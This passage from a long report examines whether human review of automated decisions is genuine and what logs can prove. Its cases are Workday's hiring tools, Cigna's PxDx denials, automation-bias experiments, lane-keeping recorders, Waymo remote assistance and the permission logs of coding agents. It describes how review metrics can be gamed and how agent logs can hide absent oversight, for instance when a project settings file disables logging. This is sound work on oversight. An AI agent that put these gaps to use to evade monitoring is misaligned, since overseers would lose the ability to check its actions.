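| Workday's bias-testing data | Refused | Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice |
| Data on its customers' applicants | Refused | The plaintiffs had not shown that Workday could legally obtain the data from its customers on demand |
| Workday's equal-opportunity documents as an employer, including its reports on its workforce | Granted | Workday uses the same tools itself, so the documents may show what it knew about differences between groups |

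The second refusal leaves the plaintiffs to seek the data from the employers. Some subpoenaed employers said the plaintiffs should ask Workday instead. The judge encouraged the parties to work out a solution.

The first refusal could discourage openness, because one of the judge's reasons was that Workday had not submitted the test data to a regulator. An employer in New York must publish the results of its bias audit, but a company that tests its tool privately under its lawyers' direction may be able to keep the results secret. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to test for bias in this way.

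In November 2026, Workday asked the court not to let the applicants sue as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. It also argues that for most of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. The court will hear these arguments on 9 March 2027.

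Per-action records could help resolve both points. An entry for each score would show whether the tool had assessed a particular applicant, and a review record would show whether anyone opened the application before the rejection. If employers have not kept these records, it will be hard to prove or disprove what Workday says about its customers' recruiters for any single job.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applicants for a popular job are rejected or hear nothing with or without AI. A tool can also change who is rejected without changing how many are.

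### The case for aggregate audits

Despite these gaps, a regulator has good reasons to begin with totals. A table of selection rates contains no names or CVs, so an employer can publish it without exposing applicants. An auditor can calculate the ratios quickly, whereas checking individual decisions means paying experts to reread applications. Totals also reveal differences between groups that a recruiter reading one application at a time would miss.

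New York's audits cover sex and ethnicity, so they cannot detect differences by age or disability, which are central to the claims against Workday. The applicant data in that case do not include ages, so the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse differences by age. In New York, auditors are not allowed to guess an applicant's sex or ethnicity when it is missing. The city's example therefore leaves out 250 people, about 9 per cent of everyone the tool assessed.

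The impact ratio also does not measure whether a tool chooses well. One submission in the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that bias cannot be reduced to such a ratio and that an audit must consider whether the scores are valid. With enough applicants, a lottery would select every group at about the same rate and have a ratio close to 1, even though it ignored qualifications.

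An audit could include some information about recruiters at little extra cost or risk to privacy. The auditor would calculate the ratio twice, once from the tool's recommendations and once from the people who moved forward. In the example with 500 men and 500 women, a change from 0.70 to 0.90 would show that recruiters had altered the outcome in women's favour. If the ratio stayed at 0.70, the auditor could not tell from it whether recruiters had read the applications.

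## Insurance claims: what review times show about human approval

American health insurers use software to check claims for payment and requests for treatment. When an insurer refuses to pay because it considers a treatment medically unnecessary, many states require one of its doctors to review the decision. The best-known dispute over whether doctors do this concerns Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

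### How PxDx works

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A patient's doctor bills Cigna with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. The software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of conditions that justify the procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for Cigna and can sign the denial. The medical director is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no denial goes out without a signature.

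One of those denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland who had taken a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

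PxDx may not count as AI. Cigna describes it as simple sorting technology, more than ten years old, that involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but ProPublica reports that a team at Cigna drew up the list, so the software did not learn it from data. The case still helps in judging oversight of AI, because a doctor can sign a denial just as quickly when a language model has proposed it.

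### From signatures to evidence

A doctor's signature on a denial is normally evidence that the doctor made the decision. At Cigna, the signatures counted against the company because its own figures showed that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials. That is 100 hours in total, or two and a half working weeks for one person.

The published figures are averages and monthly totals, not timestamps for individual claims. Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A doctor who spent eight hours reviewing these claims on each of the 41 weekdays in those months would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Because this limit can be calculated from the count alone, an outsider could have questioned the reviews even if Cigna had never measured how long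 they took.

At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read five words in 1.2 seconds, so nobody can read a patient's file in that time. A reviewer might be able to see that a diagnosis code is missing from a list, but the software has already checked that.

The average could still include some real reviews. Cigna says it sends a doctor no more than 50 claims at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 takes one minute. A doctor could spend 50 seconds on one unusual claim and ten seconds signing the other 49. But a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing all 50 took ten seconds. Only a per-action record of which claims the doctor opened could show which happened in a given batch, and a single click that signs 50 denials may not create that record.

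Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that patients have already had the treatment, and that their doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They say medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

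This defence has some force, because a longer review would add little if the only question is whether a code is on a list. But a doctor would also add little in that case, and van Terheyden's claim depended on facts in his medical record that the codes did not contain.

Cigna also points out that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through PxDx. That figure describes the software's work, not the doctors'. The number of claims in the remaining 6 per cent that doctors decided to pay would better indicate their influence, but Cigna's statement does not include it.

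### Where the litigation stands

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, patients allege that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept this promise because its doctors approved the denials.

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", contradicted the plan's plain language. He also allowed a claim to proceed under a California law that lets only licensed health professionals deny care as medically unnecessary. If doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, he reasoned, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

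At this stage of a case, a judge must treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the order doesn't establish how long the doctors took or what they looked at. It matters to other organisations because a signature alone did not get the case dismissed.

Three of the six plaintiffs suing Cigna, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had to drop out because a Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for their insurance claims. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often conceals the software's role, but they had no evidence of this. A patient can hardly disprove a statement like the medical officer's without access to the insurer's log.

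The case had not reached trial by August 2026. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court for permission to sue on behalf of a larger group. The existing schedule set the trial for the end of November 2027. A similar case in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, relies on many of the same documents and witnesses.

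### What the new state laws require

State legislatures have moved faster than the courts. Seven states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, and six others already had them, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026), an overview by RISE, a company that runs conferences for health insurers. The laws generally prohibit insurers from leaving the final decision on a denial to software.

Several of these laws would not cover a process like PxDx. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) defines AI as machine learning and related technologies that use data to train statistical models, which excludes a hand-written list. The law also forbids insurers to deny care by "algorithms" without human review. That rule might cover such a list, but it applies only to prior authorization, where a doctor asks for approval before treating the patient,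 and PxDx reviews claims after treatment. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), Arizona's law covers claims as well as prior authorization and requires a health care provider to review each one independently before a denial, whatever the source of the recommendation.

The laws also differ in the records they require. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes the rules in Washington and Iowa, and the American Medical Association describes those in Maryland. The last row of the table covers the New York Legislature's *A. 11048*, which is only a bill.

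| State | What the insurer must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Percentage of prior authorization denials that AI aided | Insurance commissioner |
| Maryland | Whether AI or other software played a part in adverse decisions | Insurance commissioner, every quarter |
| Iowa | Qualifications of the person who reviewed a denial | The provider who requested the treatment |
| New York (bill) | Time the reviewer spent on each denial | State regulator and patient |

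Washington's percentage would show how widely an insurer uses AI, but not how carefully its doctors review the results. Iowa's attestation shows that the reviewer was competent to judge the case, though not that they did so. The New York bill comes closest to requiring a review record, because a denial notice would have to state how long the reviewer spent on the patient's information and whether they read the medical records themselves or only a summary. Van Terheyden could have seen at once from such a notice how much attention his claim had received.

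These laws may not last in their current form. A December 2025 federal executive order seeks to override most state rules on AI, according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want to Limit AI in Insurance*.

### Time per case and override rate

Without waiting for a lawsuit, an organisation can find out whether its reviewers pay attention by measuring how long they spend on each case, how often they override the system, how much their decisions differ from one another's, and how many errors planted to test them they catch. The same measures work for insurance claims, job applications and AI agents' requests for permission.

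Review time is most useful for disproving specific statements. If an insurer says its doctor read a 20-page file but the log shows three seconds between opening and signing, either the statement or the log is wrong. A long time proves much less, because the doctor may have left the file open while on the phone. A short time does not prove neglect either, since an experienced reviewer can recognise a duplicate bill in a few seconds, and one who studied the file yesterday may need only a moment to sign today. The log should therefore record which documents the reviewer opened as well as the time, and an auditor should compare simple cases with other simple cases.

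The override rate means little until someone has estimated the system's error rate. Suppose software produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and the reviewers make 20 overrides. Even if every override corrects an error, the reviewers have caught no more than

20 ÷ 50 = 40 per cent

of the errors, and at least 30 remain. If only 12 of the overrides correct an error, the share falls to 24 per cent. But if the software had made just ten errors, the same 20 overrides could have caught them all. A low override rate is therefore what one would expect both from careless reviewers and from good software.

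The limit of 40 per cent is only as reliable as the figure of 50 errors, which usually comes from a sample. If experts re-examine 200 outputs at random and find ten errors, their best estimate is 5 per cent, or 50 errors in 1,000. The 95 per cent interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such samples, runs from about 2.7 to 9 per cent, or 27 to 90 errors. The maximum share of errors that 20 overrides could have caught is therefore anywhere from 22 to 74 per cent. An organisation that wants to draw conclusions about its reviewers from their overrides needs a larger sample.

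### Differences between reviewers

An organisation can compare reviewers without knowing the correct decisions, provided it assigns cases at random. If two reviewers each receive 500 cases and both override 2 per cent on average, chance will usually produce between four and 16 overrides each. If one makes a single override and the other makes 30, they are almost certainly applying different standards.

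As in the chest X-ray test, the comparison does not show who is right. Agreement can also mislead, because reviewers who all confirm everything will have identical records.

According to Cigna's scorecards, three medical directors denied roughly 121,000, 80,000 and 63,000 claims in two months, which together make up most of the denials ProPublica counted. The uneven volume may reflect how Cigna assigned the work, but it would still have given an internal auditor a good reason to start with these three.

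### Planted cases

The most direct test is to mix cases with known errors into a reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer catches. An insurer might take a claim that an independent doctor has found justified, have the software propose a denial, and see whether the medical director approves payment. The test system must keep the planted denial from reaching a real patient.

If a reviewer catches 45 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 75 per cent. Because 60 cases are only a sample of the errors the reviewer might meet, the true rate could be higher or lower. A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

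(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the measured rate (0.75), *n* is the number of planted errors (60), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result is 0.735 ± 0.107, or about 63 to 84 per cent. If the organisation requires its reviewers to catch 80 per cent, this test can't show whether the reviewer meets the requirement. With 180 catches out of 240, the range would narrow to about 69 to 80 per cent, but planted errors must be rare enough that the reviewer doesn't notice the test, so working through 240 of them would take a long time.

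The test must also include correct outputs. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 60 errors and would be useless.

Reviewers may do poorly on planted claims because their screens omit information they need. If a note in the patient's file justifies a planted claim but the screen shows only the codes, even the most attentive doctor would fail the test. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that PxDx claims lacked information as basic as the patient's gender. Such a result would give an insurer reason to change the screen before retraining the doctors. Planted errors are also an obvious way to run the test for automation bias in the draft standard prEN 18229-3.

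### How people can manipulate the measures

Each measure becomes less reliable once reviewers or their managers know that someone will judge them by it.

| Measure | Harmless reason for a suspicious figure | Way to improve the figure without better review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | The cases are simple | Leave files open, or make the software delay the "approve" button |
| Override rate | The system makes few errors | Change unimportant details to reach a target |
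| Differences between reviewers | They receive different kinds of case | Copy a colleague's answers or agree on a common rate |
| Planted cases | The planted cases are unusually hard | Plant obvious errors or warn reviewers of the test |

Managers can also push reviewers to work faster. According to a 2024 ProPublica story republished by Physicians for a National Health Program, dashboards at Cigna in early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes for a prior authorization, and some medical directors objected that they could not do a good job that quickly. An insurer that rewards speed will get short review times, and its log will make the doctors look careless when the target caused the short times. An auditor should therefore ask for the reviewers' performance targets along with the log.

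Several measures together are harder to manipulate than one. A doctor who leaves files open to appear thorough will still miss planted errors, and if a manager sets a quota for overrides, independent experts will disagree with many of them. Results on planted cases are the hardest to manipulate if someone outside the department chooses the cases and keeps them secret.

### Experiments on automation bias

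Researchers use the same method to study automation bias, giving people advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

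| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a log from a period when the system worked well would not have shown how much they differed. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists were then wrong more often than right.

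Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all completed a course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. Half of the doctors had sound advice on every case, and the other half had advice into which the researchers had put errors on three of the six. The average diagnostic accuracy score was 85 per cent with sound advice and 73 per cent with flawed advice. Many organisations would offer a certificate of AI training as evidence of oversight, but people with that training can still be substantially less accurate when the AI's advice is wrong.

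A better system can also make its users less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 field experiment, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 CVs with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV, followed its recommendations more readily and judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker AI. An employer that upgrades its hiring tool should test its recruiters again, even if they did well with the old version.

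These experiments do not show how often this happens at work. The participants knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. Errors were also far more common than in most real systems, with 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 in the mammography experiment. Frequent errors give people reason to be suspicious, so reviewers who see one error in 200 cases might do worse. On the other hand, a radiologist in a hospital can look at earlier images or ask a colleague. And following the AI is often right, as in the ear experiment. To know its catch rate, an organisation has to measure it in its own workplace.

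### Nominal human involvement in data protection law

The quality of human review matters legally under European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent, and must usually let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. These restrictions do not apply if a human makes the decision, which gives organisations an incentive to have someone sign off on the system's output without reviewing it.

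The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, said in its 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the system's results without any real influence on them does not count as human involvement. The European Data Protection Supervisor takes a similar view.

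A European insurer that worked as the plaintiffs say Cigna did would have trouble meeting these criteria. Its doctors would be competent and could refuse to sign, but they would see only codes and not consider the patient's history. The guidelines also tell organisations to record in their data protection impact assessment how much humans are involved and at what stage. An authority would still need the log to check whether reviewers work as the assessment describes.

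In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined actual reviews in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had investigated the cases. The court found that the employees' involvement was not much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. Per-action records could have shown what the employees looked at before they deactivated an account, but Uber would also have needed staff files to show that they were able to judge what they saw.

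## Automated driving

Carmakers have less choice about what to record than insurers, who largely decide for themselves what to record about their human reviewers. UN rules on automated lane keeping require a recorder that shows whether the system or the driver was in control at a given moment.

### The recorder for automated lane keeping

An automated lane keeping system steers, brakes and accelerates without further input from the driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving these systems for use at up to 130 km/h. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The driver must be ready to take over when the system issues a request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand".

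Every car with such a system needs a "data storage system for automated driving". It must make an entry for each of these events:

- activation of the system;
- deactivation, with the reason: the driver used the off switch, or steered, braked or accelerated;
- a transition demand, with one of eight reasons, such as a system failure, an unbuckled seat belt or an unplanned event like roadworks;
- reduction or suppression of the driver's input;
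- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre;
- the start of a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which the system stops the car because the driver has not responded or something has failed badly;
- a severe failure, a detected collision, or a signal that triggers the car's crash recorder;
- some lane changes, mainly those shortly before a collision or emergency.

Each entry contains the event, its reason if the list gives one, the date, and the time in hours, minutes and seconds, accurate to within one second. The software version in use at that moment must also be identifiable. Together, the entries record each change of control. Manufacturers can store more than the list requires.

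The driver cannot activate the system unless the recorder is working. If the recorder fails during a journey, the system must prompt the driver to take over. The AI Act's general logging duty has no such safeguard.

The regulation sets no minimum storage capacity. The manufacturer must document how much the recorder holds, and when it is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. A footnote mentions a figure under consideration, 2,500 timestamps for six months of use, which is about 14 a day. National and regional law determines who may read the data. The regulation requires that the entries be protected against tampering and readable through the car's standard diagnostic port, even after a serious crash.

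This part of the regulation has changed little since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a website's list of amendments, includes one that affects the recorder. An aborted lane change now means an aborted manoeuvre, which begins when a front tyre crosses the lane marking. It previously meant an aborted procedure, which begins when the indicator comes on. The next amendments go to a vote in March 2027 and concern other matters, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

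An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data around a crash, such as the car's speed, to help explain how the crash happened. The UN rule for these recorders, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, excludes the car's location, information about the driver, and the date and time from the recorded data. The lane-keeping recorder, by contrast, covers months of ordinary driving but does not have to store speed.

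After a crash, investigators can read the lane-keeping log together with the crash recorder's data. The car must be able to supply the log's entries for at least the 30 seconds before the crash recorder was triggered. To protect the driver's identity, a country can have each entry's date and time replaced by the interval between the entry and the trigger.

### One handover, second by second

In an invented example, a driver watches a film on the car's screen while the system drives at 100 km/h. The car reaches roadworks with no lane markings.

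| Time | What happens | What the recorder must store |
|---|---|---|
| 08:12:30 | The driver activates the system | Activation |
| 08:40:10 | The system detects the missing markings and asks the driver to take over; the film stops | Transition demand, unplanned event |
| 08:40:12 | The driver looks up | Nothing |
| 08:40:14 | The warning becomes stronger and the steering wheel vibrates | Nothing |
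| 08:40:17 | The driver turns the wheel and the system switches off | Deactivation, override on steering control |
| 08:40:19 | The car hits a barrier | Collision and trigger of the crash recorder |

The record proves that the system was driving until about 08:40:17 and that the driver was in control when the car hit the barrier. It also shows that the driver responded about seven seconds after the request. Unless there is a severe failure, the regulation allows at least ten seconds before the system starts to stop the car, so the driver was not late by that standard.

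Each recorded time may be wrong by up to one second, so the driver may have had control for anything from zero to four seconds before the crash. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 110 metres in four seconds, which may be enough to avoid a barrier. The order of events is more reliable than the times, because the recorder must preserve it even when two entries have the same time.

The record does not show whether the driver was looking at the road at 08:40:17. The regulation requires the car to check whether the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze, and to vary the force needed to override the steering accordingly. But the result of that check is not a required entry, so an inattentive driver who pulled hard enough on the wheel would leave the same record.

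The system can also switch off when the driver merely takes hold of the wheel after a request, if the system confirms that the driver is attentive. A log entry for this kind of deactivation would be better evidence of attention than the entry in the example, but the regulation's list of reasons for deactivation does not include it.

The record contains even less about the driver before the takeover request. The system treats drivers as available if it has detected at least two signs, such as blinking and a conscious head movement, in the past 30 seconds. Someone watching a film can easily meet that test. If the signs stop, the car gives a warning, which it does not have to record. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must ask the driver to take over. The first required entry may therefore come 45 seconds after the driver's last sign of availability, by which time a car at 130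 km/h would have travelled 1.6 kilometres.

The record also does not show whether the system should have noticed the roadworks sooner. The UN's framework document for the two recorders, quoted in Doherty (2021), set a broader aim of collecting data that could establish the cause of any crash and the status of both the system and the driver. The lane-keeping recorder captures the system's status well, but to find the cause, an investigator would also need data on what the car's sensors detected.

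### Crash reports in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, collects reports of individual crashes. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has required named manufacturers and operators to file these reports since 16 June 2025, and the requirement lasts for three years from the order's issue in April 2025. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while the driver supervises constantly.

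| Deadline | Crashes the company must report |
|---|---|
| Five days after it learns of the crash | Either kind of system: someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deploys. Automated driving systems only: a vehicle has to be towed away |
| The 15th of the following month | Automated driving systems only: other crashes with expected property damage above $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object |

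The company must report such a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The crash in the handover example would count, even though the driver had already taken over. An attempt to engage the system also counts, even if the system rejected it. Without this rule, a company could leave out crashes in which its system disengaged just before impact.

The crash report includes the vehicle's identification number, whether the system was engaged, how the vehicle was moving before the crash, the damage, the severity of any injuries, what data are available, and a written account. Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully risk fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

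NHTSA publishes most of this information, but a company can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account. Consumer Reports (2026) objected in comments to the agency that the written account can help researchers and the public understand how a crash occurred. The account is also where a company would naturally describe what a driver or remote operator did, so redacting it could remove most of the public evidence about human oversight.

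Companies can fill in fixed fields incorrectly. On its crash data page, NHTSA reports that companies had classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, which misstates who was supposed to be watching the road.

### The Waymo school bus investigation

The standing order does not require a report when a car behaves dangerously without crashing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after learning from the media that a driverless Waymo taxi had driven around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the agency to Waymo, cites a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, that lists 19 similar incidents.

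On 3 December the agency sent Waymo a much longer list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked for:

- Waymo's approach to stopped school buses, including the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed;
- each vehicle's identification number, original software version and areas of operation, and how often it had encountered a stopped school bus;
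- complaints, crash reports, claims, lawsuits and citations from the previous three years, with the related documents;
- for each incident, the time, GPS position and software version, whether a human supervisor was on board, and when the supervisor or the system requested remote assistance;
- video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after it, and all video of any remote assistance;
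- a reconstruction of the car's planned path and its predictions of other road users' movements, with an explanation of its decisions;
- tests and analyses, software changes made or planned, and procedures for restricting or grounding the fleet;
- Waymo's own assessment of the causes and risks.

The number of encounters matters because 19 violations in 200 encounters would be a rate 100 times higher than 19 in 20,000. The standing order's crash reports cannot provide this kind of count.

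NHTSA's request is less precise about remote staff. If a supervisor was on board, Waymo had to describe the full interaction between that person and the remote staff. For a driverless car, the only detail about remote help listed for each incident is the time of the system's call for help. NHTSA would have to find the staff's reply in the video or other documents.

An incident on 12 January 2026 showed why a remote agent's reply matters. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal transport accident investigator, NTSB, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.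 The month before, Waymo had told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update.

A record of who was in control would list only the automated system for this episode, since the agent supplied information and did not drive. Yet the car moved off after the human agent gave it the wrong answer. The preliminary report gives the question, the answer and the agent's location, but not what the agent could see on the screen or how long they took to reply. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether the agent was careless or had a poor image on the screen.

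In a later request about school zones, NHTSA added two questions about remote assistance, one about where it came from and one about any latency. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions, but the answers are blank.

Remote staff do different jobs, and a useful log would have to distinguish between those jobs. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. Remote staff elsewhere may have more direct control. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed a crash report with NHTSA for an incident classified as a remote operator collision. To cover such a crash, a record of who was in control would need to include the remote operator as an option, as well as the system and the driver.

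### Why regulators could prescribe the fields

A car with lane keeping has few possible control states, and it detects nearly every change between them. It already has to process a turn of the steering wheel, an unbuckled belt or a request to take over, so recording these events takes little extra work. Regulators could also enforce the recording requirement in practice, because a manufacturer cannot get approval for its lane keeping system without the recorder.

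According to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the recorder's data might help settle liability but that this was not the main objective. If it had been, regulators would have needed to agree on much more, including how to record the driver's attention.

A list of handovers between driver and system is of little use when nobody in the car is expected to drive. In June 2026 the UN adopted its first global rules for fully automated vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules require data recording, and a correction to the draft, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. It is unclear whether the older lane-keeping rules will follow, a question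 Sweden raised in January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

The same method would suit other systems in which a person visibly takes over or approves something. A rule for hiring tools could require them to log each time they display a ranking and each time a recruiter opens, confirms or changes it, and to stop working if logging fails. Authorities could then compare competing products, which the AI Act's open wording makes difficult.

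Reasons for an override would be much harder to prescribe. A car can detect whether its driver overrode the system with the wheel or a pedal, and the regulation accepts this as the reason. The equivalent record for a recruiter would show that they changed an applicant's position with the mouse, which wouldn't tell the applicant why.

Mistakes are even harder to identify in a log. The agent's wrong "No" in Austin would have looked like any other answer. A regulator cannot require the log to mark an answer as wrong, but it can require the system to keep the question, the answer, the time of each and the image the agent saw, so that someone can check the answer later.

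## Software agents in offices and coding

A software agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, each time for a different kind of action, whereas a car with lane keeping hands over control a few times per journey. The AI Act does not list ordinary coding and office work as high-risk uses, so the log's contents mostly depend on the maker's default settings and on what the customer changes. The same product would be high-risk if it were used to rank job applicants.

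### How an agent's work becomes a log

An agent is a language model working in a loop. The model reads a request and proposes a tool call, other software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next step. Some tool calls need permission, which can come from a person, a fixed rule or another AI model.

Suppose an employee of a travel company asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to summarise a file of customer complaints and email the summary to an outside consultant. Anthropic publishes a detailed description of the log. If an administrator has switched logging on but left the other settings alone, it would contain roughly this:

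| Time | What happens | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The employee types the request | Prompt: its length, not its wording |
| 09:00:04 | The model proposes opening the complaints file | Model request: model, duration, cost, amount of text |
| 09:00:04 | A standing rule allows this | Decision: "Read", accepted, source "config" |
| 09:00:05 | The agent reads the file | Result: success, duration, size |
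| 09:00:20 | The model proposes sending the email | Model request, as above |
| 09:00:24 | The employee clicks "Yes" | Decision: "mcp_tool", accepted, source "user_temporary" |
| 09:00:25 | The mail program sends the email | Result: success, duration, size |

Each entry has a time and a session number. A second number links all the entries that followed from one prompt, and a third links each decision to its result. An auditor can therefore follow the sequence and see that a person answered the request at 09:00:24. If the employee had clicked "No", the log would contain a decision but no result.

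But the log does not show that the action the employee approved was an email. By default, it uses the same label, "mcp_tool", for every program the customer has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to other programs. The administrator can switch on more detail, which adds the program's name and the instructions it received. The log cuts off any value after 512 characters, so it would include the consultant's address but only the first few lines of a long email. Recording complete texts requires further settings.

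According to Anthropic, the same product can produce all three levels of detail: totals (such as the number of sessions and the cost), individual events like those in the table, and "traces", which show how long each step took and which step caused which. The trace separately measures how long the agent waited for a permission decision. In the example the agent waited four seconds, so the employee can't have looked at the request for longer than that. Traces are still a test feature and are off by default.

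### What counts as a user's decision

Claude Code logs permission decisions as a separate event type, with a source field that distinguishes a person's answer from an automatic one. This is more than most records in the earlier cases provide. But an auditor who only counted entries with a "user" source could badly miscount the human decisions.

A single click can cover many actions. The source "user_temporary" can mean that the employee approved one action or that they allowed all file edits for the rest of the session. In an ordinary session, the later edits are logged with the source "config". In unattended sessions, such as overnight jobs, the later actions also have a "user" source. If an employee has saved a rule that allows a command and an overnight job runs that command 300 times, the log can contain 300 user approvals even though no one was at the keyboard.

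A "config" entry can reflect company policy, an employee's personal rules, the chosen permission mode or a tool that is always safe, and the entry does not show which of these applied. It can also reflect some technical failures of the permission request. Older versions of the software recorded those failures as user rejections, so an auditor comparing rejection rates over a year would have to check whether the software had changed.

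The user's name can also be missing from the log. When several people work with Claude in a shared chat channel, the agent runs under the organisation's identity, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the user fields to identify who made a request. Unless the administrator has locked the settings, a developer or a settings file in a software project can switch off part of the log. A gap in the log may therefore mean that nobody used the agent, or that somebody used it on a project with such a file.

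### Four sets of documentation compared

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar log. OpenAI (2026) lists prompts, approval decisions, tool results and decisions to allow or block network connections among the events Codex can export. According to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026), the export is off by default and omits the text of prompts unless the customer opts in. Business and education customers can also get logs from OpenAI's compliance platform. According to the software company Elastic, those logs do contain Codex prompts and responses.

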